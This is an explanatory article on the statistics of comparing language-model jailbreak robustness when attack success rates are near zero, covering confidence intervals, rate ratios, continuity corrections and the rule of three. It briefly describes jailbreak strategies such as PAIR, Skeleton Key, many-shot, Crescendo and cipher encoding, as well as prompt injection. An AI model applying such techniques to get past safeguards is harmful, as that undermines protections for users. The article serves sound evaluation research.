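# Comparing jailbreak robustness when attack success rates are close to zero

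## What an attack success rate measures

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or running a fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get the model to comply anyway. It may put the request in a role-play, encode it in a cipher, or add a string of characters that a search program found to work. To measure how well a model resists, testers apply one or more jailbreaks to a set of harmful requests and count how often the model produces harmful output. They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of requests, or of attempts, on which a judge decided that the attack had succeeded.

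An ASR of 40% or 70% is fairly easy to interpret. The rate is harder to interpret when a test produces no successes, or only two or three, because a single lucky attempt can then change the ranking of two models or multiply the apparent gap between them.

### Requests, attempts and judges

A request is one harmful goal in a test set, such as getting instructions for setting up a phishing website. An attempt is one prompt produced by the attack and sent to the model, along with the model's response. The judge that labels the response can be a person, but most tests use a language model or a simpler classifier, whose mistakes strongly affect the measured success rate when real successes are rare.

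The benchmarking consortium MLCommons calculates the attack success rate by dividing the number of violating responses to attacked prompts by the number of responses evaluated (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). It scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives the user practical help. In nine of the eleven hazard categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. Some other researchers count anything short of an explicit refusal as a success, while others require a response that fulfils the harmful goal. Maple and colleagues give these differences as one reason why they could not always reproduce published rates.

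The denominator varies as well. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ASR, despite its name, usually gives the fraction of attack goals met, not the fraction of attacks that worked. If testers make ten attempts on each of 100 requests and succeed once on each of five requests, the ASR is 0.5% calculated over attempts and 5% over requests.

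Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Researchers score it by attack success rate too, but they must also decide whether an attack succeeds once it diverts the agent or only if it achieves the attacker's whole goal.

### The observed rate and the true rate

Chouldechova and colleagues explain what an ASR is evidence of by comparing it to a drug trial. In such a trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment might be alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages accurately describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor wants to know about other patients, for whom they are only evidence. Statisticians call the number computed from the sample an estimate and the unknown quantity in the wider population an estimand.

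An observed ASR estimates the true rate, which is the probability of success over all the requests and attacks that the test set is meant to represent. The true rate is defined only once the testers have specified what counts as a success, the population of requests, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's method and the model's settings. Two tests that differ on any of these points may be estimating different true rates, so comparing their ASRs can mislead no matter how many requests each test contains.

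In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic treats benchmarks in general the same way. He supposes that a test's questions are random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. This assumption is convenient but false for jailbreak tests. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 models. They kept only the prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two models, then ranked these by how many models had answered safely. Two reviewers picked 24 prompts that were short, clear and easy to transform from the top 75 in each hazard category. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a random sample of each hazard. An attack success rate measured on these prompts is most informative about requests that would pass the same filter.

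A test set can include requests from outside the population it is meant to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten "Political Activities" prompts in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. They judged that answering one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless. Error bars don't correct for this mismatch. The statistics below address only the chance variation in which requests and responses were sampled.

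### The binomial model and the standard error

Suppose testers draw n requests independently from the population and make one attempt on each. If the true rate is p, the number of successes X follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The requests need not be equally hard. If each is a fresh random draw, the chance of success before the request is known is p. The independence assumption is easier to violate, and it fails when testers make many attempts on the same request.

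The formula shows how much the measured rate can vary by chance. If a model's true rate is 1%, a test of 100 requests will produce no successes about 37% of the time, one success another 37%, two 18%, and three or more 8%.

The standard error summarises this scatter: it is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true rate over many repetitions of the test. For an observed rate p̂ from n attempts, testers estimate it as

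SE = √( p̂ (1 − p̂) / n )

and the textbook 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below p̂ to 1.96 above it. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, work through a test with 75 successes on 150 requests. The observed rate is 50%, the standard error is about 4.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval, which they compute by a slightly different method, runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

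A 95% confidence procedure is one whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* adopts this definition from the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If many teams each drew 150 fresh requests and computed an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Any single interval either contains it or does not, so the 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies between 41.7% and 58.3%.

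Greenland and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that even the long-run figure holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. Given those assumptions, one can say that the values inside a single interval are relatively compatible with the data. As an example of the persistent misreading, the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* cites a 1999 study that endorsed the claim that an interval shows where the true mean "is likely to reside".

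### How large the test sets are

The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so the size of the test set matters. Beyer and colleagues say jailbreak sets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. AdvBench, one of the most widely used, has 520, StrongREJECT has 313, and JailbreakBench has 100. Researchers often test on only part of a set, and Beyer and colleagues found evaluations with as few as 40 or 50 prompts. They also list a few larger sets, such as HarmfulQA with 1,920 prompts, which they describe as highly repetitive.

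Researchers use small sets partly because attacks can take a lot of computation. GCG, an attack that searches for an effective suffix, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request at its default settings. Beyer and colleagues grant that 50 requests can be enough to demonstrate a large effect, but smaller effects need larger sets, even when rates are far from zero. OpenAI researchers had reported that o1 improved on earlier models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated from the published chart that o1 had properly answered 232 of the 250 harmless prompts in the public set, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight. Beyer and colleagues thought the overall finding held only because OpenAI had also tested on larger internal sets.

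Test sets have since grown in only some papers. A survey from mid-2025, *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), still describes question sets and prompt collections of between 50 and 939 items. Some 2026 papers use larger sets. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports its main results on 1,239 malicious queries, and *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) includes a set of 1,442 alongside AdvBench. Others still use the older, established sets, such as *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), which relies on AdvBench and 200 requests from HarmBench. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark uses 264 requests, although the consortium's general safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language.

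*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested each model with 73 jailbreak prompts. On each of three models, 18 to 20 prompts timed out. One of the three, qwen3:1.7b, produced eight vulnerable responses, or 11% of the prompts sent and 15% of those completed.

The number of attacked prompts has grown much faster, because researchers combine each request with many jailbreaks. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) and *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) all build their tests this way, and *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) builds its prompt collection the same way.

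| Source | Requests | Jailbreaks per request | Attacked prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AlcaTRAz* | 1,120 | 22 | 24,640 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (test half) | 404 | 12 | 4,848 |
| *Exclusive Unlearning* (larger set) | 217 | 20 | 4,340 |
| *The Art of the Jailbreak* | 125 | 912 | 114,000 |

A few recent sets contain two or three times as many requests as AdvBench, but many tests still use only a few hundred. This can be hard to notice when a paper reports tens of thousands of attacked prompts. Request counts may also overstate how many distinct requests a set contains. *AlcaTRAz* merges AdvBench with JailbreakBench, two sets that overlap according to Beyer and colleagues, so some of its 1,120 requests may be near-duplicates.

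### Two models and 100 requests

Take two models, A and B. Testers send both of them the same 100 requests, using the same jailbreak and making one attempt per request. The judge finds no successes against A and three against B, so the observed ASRs are 0% and 3% of requests. A reader of these results might conclude any of the following:

- A cannot be jailbroken.
- A is infinitely better than B, because 3% divided by 0% has no finite value.
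- A is better than B.

"Cannot be jailbroken" means that A's true attack success rate is exactly zero. "Infinitely better" is a claim about the ratio of the two true rates, and "better" is a claim only about which rate is lower. All three claims are about more than the 100 requests tested, and each needs its own calculation.

### Near zero is a matter of counts

The results for A and B are near-zero results because the counts are 0 and 3. The percentages alone would not make them so. Write k for the number of successes, so that p̂ = k/n. Dividing the standard error by the rate itself gives

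SE / p̂ = √( (1 − p̂) / k ) ≈ 1/√k when p̂ is small

The number of attempts has dropped out. For a low rate, relative precision depends almost entirely on how many successes the testers saw.

How precise an ASR of 0.5% is depends on the number of attempts. If it comes from 1,000 successes in 200,000 independent attempts, the standard error is about 3% of the rate, and the 95% interval runs from 0.47% to 0.53%. If it comes from one success in 200 attempts, the standard error is about as large as the rate. One more success would have doubled the ASR to 1%, and one fewer would have made it zero. The textbook 95% interval runs from about −0.5% to 1.5%, even though an ASR can't be negative.

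For model A, the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero and an interval with no width, although 100 requests are too few to establish the rate exactly. The result for model B is not much better, with a standard error of 1.7 points on a rate of 3%. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) identifies the zero-width interval as a failure of the textbook method, which relies on a normal approximation that needs more data than many tests provide.

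A published percentage can be based on only a few unsafe responses. Maple and colleagues report that, without a jailbreak, 1.56% of responses to requests about violent crime were unsafe. Eight models each answered 24 such requests, so three of the 192 responses were unsafe. Their top grade, "Excellent", requires a violating-response rate of 0.1% or less. Without a jailbreak, each model answers 264 requests in total, so one violation gives a rate of 0.38%, and only a model with no violations can earn the grade.

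## Why the ratio of two small rates can become infinite

The claim that model A is infinitely better than model B rests on the rate ratio, which is one model's success rate divided by another's. If testers saw kA successes in nA attempts on A, and kB successes in nB attempts on B, the ratio of B's rate to A's is

R = (kB / nB) / (kA / nA)

When both models face the same number of attempts, the n's cancel and R is the ratio of the success counts. In the running example R is 3/0, which is undefined, but people call it infinite because the ratio grows without limit as A's rate approaches zero. Inverting it gives 0/3, which is finite, but a ratio of zero would still mean that attacks on A never work.

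If one of the three successes had come against A instead of B, A would have one success and B two, so B's rate would be only twice A's. The table shows this case and others, with two more ways of comparing the models. The percentage reduction is the amount by which A's rate falls below B's, as a percentage of B's rate.

| Successes against A (of 100) | Successes against B (of 100) | Rate ratio, B to A | Difference | Percentage reduction |
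|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | infinite | 3 points | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 points | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 point | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 point | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 point | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 points | undefined |

One success against A would lower the ratio from infinity to 3, and a second would lower it to 1.5. At higher rates, one more success barely changes the ratio. If attacks had succeeded 40 times against A and 70 times against B, one more success against A would lower the ratio from 1.75 to 1.71.

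### Two identical models

Chance alone often produces an infinite ratio. Take two models with the same true rate of 1%, and test each on its own 100 independent requests, with one attempt per request. The probability that a given model scores zero is 0.99^100, or about 0.366. The probability that exactly one of the two scores zero is

2 × 0.366 × (1 − 0.366) ≈ 0.464

In about 46% of such comparisons, attacks succeed against only one of the two equally robust models, so the ratio of its measured success rate to the other model's is infinite.

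| Result for two models with a true rate of 1% | Observed ratio, higher to lower | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one scores zero | infinite | 46.4% |
| Both score zero | undefined | 13.4% |
| Both have the same count, above zero | 1 | 17.5% |
| Both above zero, one count at least double the other | 2 or more | 20.2% |
| Both above zero, counts closer than that | between 1 and 2 | 2.5% |

The correct ratio is 1, and the test gives it about one time in six. When the ratio is infinite, the losing model usually has only one or two successful attacks against it. But in about 6% of all comparisons, the ratio is infinite and the losing model has three or more, which is at least as lopsided as the result for A and B.

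A larger test helps only if it raises the expected number of successes, np, where n is the number of requests and p is the true success rate. The chance of scoring zero is roughly e^(−np), so it is almost the same for 1,000 requests at a true rate of 0.1% as for 100 requests at 1%. The chance that exactly one of two identical models scores zero peaks at 50%, when each can expect about 0.7 successes, and falls to about 1% when each can expect five. A test set that was large enough for older models can therefore become too small as models improve.

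These figures assume that testers send each model a separate set of requests. If both models receive the same requests, as A and B did, the easier requests tend to succeed against both, so an infinite ratio between equally robust models becomes somewhat rarer.

### The standard error of the log ratio

A rate ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its chance variation is lopsided. Statisticians usually work with its natural logarithm, which is more nearly symmetrical and turns the division into a subtraction:

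ln R = ln p̂B − ln p̂A

A small change in p̂ changes ln p̂ by that amount divided by p̂. The standard error of ln p̂ is therefore about SE/p̂, the relative standard error from the previous section. Its square is (1 − p̂)/k, which is the same as 1/k − 1/n. For two independent tests the squared standard errors add up, so

SE(ln R) ≈ √( 1/kA − 1/nA + 1/kB − 1/nB )

*Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula for medical trials. The 95% interval for the ratio itself runs from R / e^(1.96 × SE) to R × e^(1.96 × SE).

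If one of 100 attempts succeeds against A and three of 100 succeed against B, R is 3 and its interval runs from about 0.3 to 28. The data are consistent with B being about 28 times as easy to jailbreak as A or about three times as hard. With 100 and 300 successes in 10,000 attempts each, R is still 3, but the interval runs only from 2.4 to 3.8.

Most of the uncertainty in the smaller test comes from the term 1/kA. It equals 1 when A has a single success, while 1/kB is 0.33 and each 1/n is 0.01. At kA = 0 the term has no finite value, so the formula no longer works. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* (Möller and Ahrenfeldt, 2021) shows what happens as the count approaches zero, treating it as if it could take fractional values. With the group without events in the numerator, the estimate and the lower confidence limit shrink to zero while the upper limit goes to infinity,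 so the interval ends up covering every possible ratio. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, fails by giving an interval with no width. No resample of A's 100 failures contains a success, so every resample gives a ratio of zero.

Möller and Ahrenfeldt attribute this to the formula rather than the data. They argue that if a fall from 10% to 1% can be strong evidence that a treatment works, a fall from 10% to 0% in a trial of the same size can't be weaker evidence. In one of their examples, none of the 100 patients in the first group has an event, compared with 10 of 100 in the second. They change one non-event in the first group to an event, which deliberately weakens the result, and then apply the usual formula. The one-sided 95% upper limit for the first group's rate divided by the second's is 0.55. The second group's rate is therefore at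 least 1.8 times the first's, although the data give no upper limit for that multiple.

The running example has too few successes for that. Applying the same procedure to A and B gives an upper limit of 2.2, so A's true rate could still be about double B's. Score intervals are a better method, and they give limits for a ratio without altering any data.

### Adding a small constant

A common way to get a finite ratio is to add a constant c, called a continuity correction, to each model's counts of successes and failures. Since A and B faced the same number of attempts, the corrected ratio is (3 + c)/(0 + c), or 1 + 3/c.

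| Constant added to each count | Corrected ratio, B to A | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 | 0.06 to 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.4 to 134 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 to 35 |

An analyst can produce any ratio above 1 from the same two results by changing c. The traditional choice is 0.5, which Wei and colleagues trace to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, but nothing in the results for A and B makes 7 a better estimate than 4 or 31. The intervals are more informative than the ratios because all three intervals include 1, so the results are consistent with no difference between A and B.

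The constant can even make two models look different when neither test had a success. Suppose one model has no successes in 1,000 attempts and another has none in 100. Adding 0.5 gives them rates of about 0.05% and 0.5%, so the second model looks ten times worse only because testers attacked it less. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, warns of this bias in its handbook. It reports that Sweeting and colleagues proposed in 2004 to correct it by making each group's constant proportional to the reciprocal of the other group's size. In this example the constants become about 0.91 for the larger test and 0.09 for the smaller one, and the corrected ratio is exactly 1. When the two tests are the same size, as with A and B, both constants are still 0.5, so the method changes nothing.

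Medical researchers have studied these corrections closely because their meta-analyses often combine many small trials of rare events. Cochrane says that adding a fixed 0.5 usually biases a study's estimate towards no difference and overstates its variance. Wei and colleagues ran simulations with 10 or 50 people per group and a control rate of 5% or 15%. Adding 0.5 produced the widest intervals, and in most settings these contained the true ratio more often than the intended 95% of the time. Adding 1 produced the narrowest intervals, but at some true ratios these missed the true value too often. Wei and colleagues also proposed a variant that treats the two rates slightly differently, and still found 0.5 to be among the best constants for it.

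The choice has affected published results. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard way of pooling trials, combines their counts before dividing, so it needs a constant only if the same cell is zero in every trial. Cochrane's software adds 0.5 anyway. *The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials* (Tsujimoto and colleagues, 2024) found that the constant noticeably shifted the pooled odds ratio in about 30% of meta-analyses. (An odds ratio is almost the same as a rate ratio when events are rare.) *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews* (Ades, Caldwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of antibiotics during labour that used the correction and understated how well the treatment prevented infection in newborns by a factor of nearly two.

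The constant can also reverse the direction of an estimate. In *Newer-Generation Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, Hayes, Lewis and Lewis reanalysed trial data on suicide events using several methods. The Mantel–Haenszel method gave an odds ratio of 0.72 without the constant and 1.37 with it. Both intervals included 1, so neither analysis established a difference, but the estimates alone would suggest opposite conclusions.

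In a meta-analysis, the correction constant is often avoidable because other trials can supply the events that one trial lacks. Testers who have run only one comparison between A and B have no other trials to use, so the corrected ratio they publish depends as much on the constant as on the models.

### Ratio, difference and percentage reduction

The main argument for ratios is that attackers can try many times. Suppose two models have true rates of 0.01% and 0.1%. The difference is only 0.09 percentage points, but someone who makes 10,000 attempts can expect one success against the first model and ten against the second. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for a first success is 10,000 for the first model and 1,000 for the second. The ratio of the rates conveys this tenfold gap in the attempts needed, while the difference does not.

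Ratios have a weakness too, because they don't show how high the rates are. True rates of 0.0001% and 0.001% also differ by a factor of ten, but the same 10,000 attempts would produce an average of only 0.01 and 0.1 successes. The difference between rates can also account for repeated attempts if it is multiplied by the number of attempts, so a difference of 0.09 percentage points over 10,000 attempts means nine extra successes on average. The argument for ratios also concerns true rates, and a test with two or three successes gives a very imprecise estimate of their ratio. If each model has k successes and rates are low, the standard error of the log ratio is about √(2/k). Each model then needs about 16 successes for the 95% interval to extend no further than a factor of two on either side of the estimate.

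Unlike a ratio, the difference between two rates is always finite. In a test of 100 attempts per model, one more success changes the difference by one percentage point, whether the counts are 0 and 3 or 40 and 43. Cochrane considers differences straightforward to interpret and especially useful for weighing benefits against harms. A developer faces that kind of trade-off when deciding whether a defence justifies the extra refusals it causes.

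The difference between two rates is always finite, but it can be hard to interpret. Cochrane points out that a difference of two percentage points could be a minor change from 58% to 60% or a potentially important one from 1% to 3%. When both rates are below 1%, they differ by less than one point, so every comparison looks close. A difference of zero between two scores of zero doesn't show that the models are equal. Cochrane's handbook notes that very low risks are compatible with very large or very small ratios, so two zeros don't show which group has the higher risk. It also cites simulations in which methods based on differences gave intervals that were too wide for rare events and had little power to detect real effects.

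A percentage reduction stays finite when the better model, A, has zero successes, but it is then 100% whether B had one success or 70. Just below 100%, small changes in the percentage hide large changes in the ratio. A 99% reduction means that the rate fell by a factor of 100, and a 99.9% reduction means that it fell by a factor of 1,000.

For near-zero results, the difference between the two rates is the safer summary, provided the counts appear beside it. Counts such as "0 of 100 against 3 of 100" let readers calculate any of the three measures and see how few successes each is based on.

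### Zeros on a logarithmic chart

Researchers often plot low success rates on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. This spreads out rates such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, which would crowd together near the bottom of an ordinary chart. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a rate of zero can't be plotted on the axis.

Some plotting programs leave a zero off a logarithmic axis, so the model with the best score disappears from the chart. Others draw it at the bottom edge. Authors sometimes replace the zero with a small positive number, which causes the same problem as adding a constant. If they plot A's zero at 0.1%, B's 3% appears about 1.5 orders of magnitude above it. If they plot it at 0.01%, the gap grows to about 2.5, although the results haven't changed. A "symmetric log" axis, which is linear near zero and logarithmic further out, can show zero, but the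 author must choose where the scale switches, and that choice determines the visible gap.

Astronomers have long plotted objects too faint to detect as upper limits, marked with a downward arrow. The same symbol would suit a model with no observed successful attacks, since its position would depend on the number of attempts and a stated confidence level.

### The "factor greater than 240"

A well-known claim about a jailbreak defence shows how much a large ratio can depend on a few successes. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly train their systems to block similar ones. In the strongest version, the developer sees one successful example of each attack strategy. A language model writes about 1,000 variations per strategy, and the developer uses these to fine-tune a classifier that screens prompts before they reach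 the main model. The paper reported that this reduced the attack success rate by a "factor greater than 240" on new attacks that used the same strategies.

They tested six strategies:

- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works
- ReNeLLM, which hides the request in a task such as completing a table or a Python script
- Skeleton Key, which asks the model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing
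- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying
- Crescendo, which leads up to the request over several turns of conversation
- Cipher, which encodes the request

The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, each behind the same input classifier. Peng and colleagues ran the strategies on one training set and two test sets, each containing 100 behaviours chosen at random from AdvBench, with no overlap between sets. They left out any strategy that never succeeded against a given model before the defence was in place, since there was no success rate to reduce. The only such case was many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4o.

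That leaves 17 combinations of strategy and model, or 1,700 attacks if each behaviour counts once per combination. The appendix charts the results by model and by strategy but gives no success counts. The reduction factor still limits the possible counts. Even if all 1,700 attacks had worked before the defence, a reduction by a factor of more than 240 would leave at most seven successes. If half had worked, it would leave at most three. The next table starts with four pairs of counts that would give a factor of 240 and adds one or two successes after the defence.

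| Successes before the defence (of 1,700) | Successes after | Factor | With one more success | With two more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 120 | 80 |
| 480 | 2 | 240 | 160 | 120 |
| 960 | 4 | 240 | 192 | 160 |
| 1,680 | 7 | 240 | 210 | 187 |

Luck in the other direction would have raised the factor, and in the first row one fewer success would have made it infinite. In the third row, the formula for the log ratio gives a 95% interval from about 90 to 640. This interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 1,700 attacks as independent when the same 100 behaviours recur across strategies and models.

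The seven successes fall in at most seven of the 17 combinations of strategy and model. The defence therefore blocked every attack in at least ten combinations, and the factor for each of those is infinite. Peng and colleagues avoided infinite factors by averaging success rates across strategies and models.

The defence still has a large effect on these attacks, since the factor in every row of the table is at least 80 even after two more successes. There is too little data to tell whether the true factor is nearer 100 or 500. Peng and colleagues also report an average reduction of 99.6%, which sounds less precise, although after rounding it covers factors from about 220 to 290.

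The paper's second headline figure is smaller but better measured. On modified versions of attacks that the classifier had not been trained on, such as Cipher prompts in Morse code, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. If half of 1,700 such attacks had worked before the defence, about 55 would have worked after it, and one more success would change the factor by less than 2%.

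## Confidence intervals for a single rate at or near zero

To evaluate the claim that model A cannot be jailbroken, testers need to know how high A's true attack success rate could be, given that none of 100 attempts succeeded. They don't need to look at model B, because the claim is only about A.

Doctors face the same question when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary wards without cardiac monitors. None of the first 100 patients has a cardiac arrest, which suggests that the risk is low but doesn't show that it is zero. A confidence interval would show how large the risk could still be. But *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) pointed out that the usual approximate methods don't work when no events have occurred, and that studies often gave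 no interval in such cases.

### Why the textbook interval and the bootstrap have no width

The textbook interval has zero width when 0 of 100 attacks succeed because its standard error is calculated from the observed rate in place of the unknown true rate. This treats the true rate as zero, in which case every repeat of the test would also give zero successes.

The bootstrap has the same problem, because it treats the observed results as if they were the whole population. Drawing more resamples doesn't help.

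A zero-width interval at zero misses any true rate above zero, and tests often produce no successes when the true rate is low. If the true rate is 0.5%, 61% of tests with 100 attempts produce no successes, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 39% of tests. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, note that for any fixed number of attempts, the interval's coverage falls towards zero as the true rate does.

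Coverage doesn't improve steadily with more attempts. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues calculated that it climbs to 94.5% at 591 attempts, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one success, which make up about 15% of tests. The upper limit of their interval is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% at 591 attempts and just below it at 592, so all of these intervals start to miss the true rate at once. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 attempts and drops to 85.2% at 954, when the intervals from tests with two successes start to miss.

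Textbooks often say the interval is safe if the expected number of successes, np, is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show this rule is unreliable even for very large samples. Worst-case coverage is at most 87.5% with a threshold of 5 and 92.6% with a threshold of 10. Testers also can't check the rule directly, because it depends on the true rate they are trying to estimate.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

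A better method starts from the probability of the result. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 attempts, the upper bound is 2.95%. If A's true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts would be less than 5%. Lower rates, such as 1% or 2%, remain compatible with the result at this level of confidence.

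Taking logarithms gives a simpler version. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. A test that would produce three successes on average has about a 5% chance of producing none, so a result of zero is evidence against any true rate that would give more than three on average.

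The approximation always errs on the high side, and the error soon becomes small.

| Attempts, all failures | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.2991% | 0.3% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They wanted surgeons to remember it whenever they read about a complication rate of zero, or whenever a procedure had not yet led to a disaster in their own practice.

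A 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand helped to popularise the rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of its examples, about contrast agents given to patients before a scan. An established agent causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the zero is almost no evidence that the new agent is safer.

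The top grade in the MLCommons benchmark has the same problem. A model with no violations in the 264 responses without a jailbreak meets the standard, but the upper bound on its violation rate is about 1.1%, or 11 times the 0.1% threshold.

### Four two-sided intervals

The exact bound gives only an upper limit on the true rate. A two-sided interval also has a lower limit, which becomes useful once at least one attack succeeds. Four methods are common, and all give an interval of nonzero width even when no attacks succeed.

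The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the exact calculation to any number of successes k. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. With no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025.

The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, but it avoids the substitution that ruins the textbook method. For each candidate rate p, it calculates the standard error from p itself and keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

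|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p (1 − p) / n )

Write z for 1.96. When p̂ is zero, squaring both sides gives p² ≤ z² p (1 − p) / n. Dividing by p and rearranging gives

p ≤ z² / (n + z²)

The interval therefore runs from zero to about 3.84/(n + 3.84).

The other two methods are Bayesian. They start with a prior, a probability distribution describing the analyst's beliefs about the true rate before the test, and update it with the results to get a posterior distribution. The analyst then reports the middle 95% of the posterior, called a 95% credible interval. Given the prior and the model, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

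The prior for a success rate is usually a beta distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0% and 100%.

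The next table gives the upper limits for model A. The last column shows the probability of no successes in 100 attempts if the true rate equaled the limit.

| Method | Upper limit with no successes | For 0 of 100 | Chance of 0 of 100 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 2.95% | 5.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 1 − 0.025^(1/n) | 3.62% | 2.5% |
| Wilson, two-sided | z² / (n + z²) | 3.70% | 2.3% |
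| Uniform prior, two-sided | 1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1)) | 3.59% | 2.6% |
| Jeffreys prior, two-sided | 97.5th percentile of Beta(½, n + ½), about 2.5/n | 2.47% | 8.2% |

Three of the two-sided methods give nearly the same upper limit. The Jeffreys limit is about a third lower, and a model whose true attack success rate equals that limit would still produce no successful attacks in about one test out of twelve. The Jeffreys limit is therefore a poor choice for showing that a rate is low.

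The uniform-prior interval starts at 0.025%, so it excludes a true rate of zero even though no attack succeeded. The lower limit is above zero because the method always leaves 2.5% of the posterior below the interval, so it is not evidence that A can be jailbroken.

The Clopper-Pearson and uniform-prior intervals differ, though analysts sometimes treat them as the same. Bowyer and colleagues describe Clopper-Pearson as the Bayesian interval with the uniform prior removed. In their formulas, for k successes in n attempts, the uniform-prior interval takes both limits from Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). Clopper-Pearson takes its upper limit from Beta(k + 1, n − k) and its lower limit from Beta(k, n − k + 1), so no single prior produces both. With no successes, the uniform-prior upper limit for n attempts equals the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for n + 1 attempts.

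### One-sided and two-sided limits

The upper limits of 2.95% and 3.62% differ because the two exact methods divide the permitted error differently. A one-sided 95% bound allows a 5% chance that the upper limit is too low. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of that and a 2.5% chance that the lower limit is too high. With no successes, the lower limit is zero and can't be too high, but the upper limit still allows only a 2.5% chance of error, so it is the same as a one-sided 97.5% bound. The corresponding shortcut is 3.7/n.

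The one-sided and two-sided limits are both correct at their stated confidence. A claim that a model is robust needs only an upper bound, so the one-sided limit suits it better. Testers should choose between them before seeing the results. If they plan a two-sided interval but switch to the one-sided bound whenever they find no successes, the two permitted errors can add up to 7.5%, which lowers the guaranteed coverage to 92.5%.

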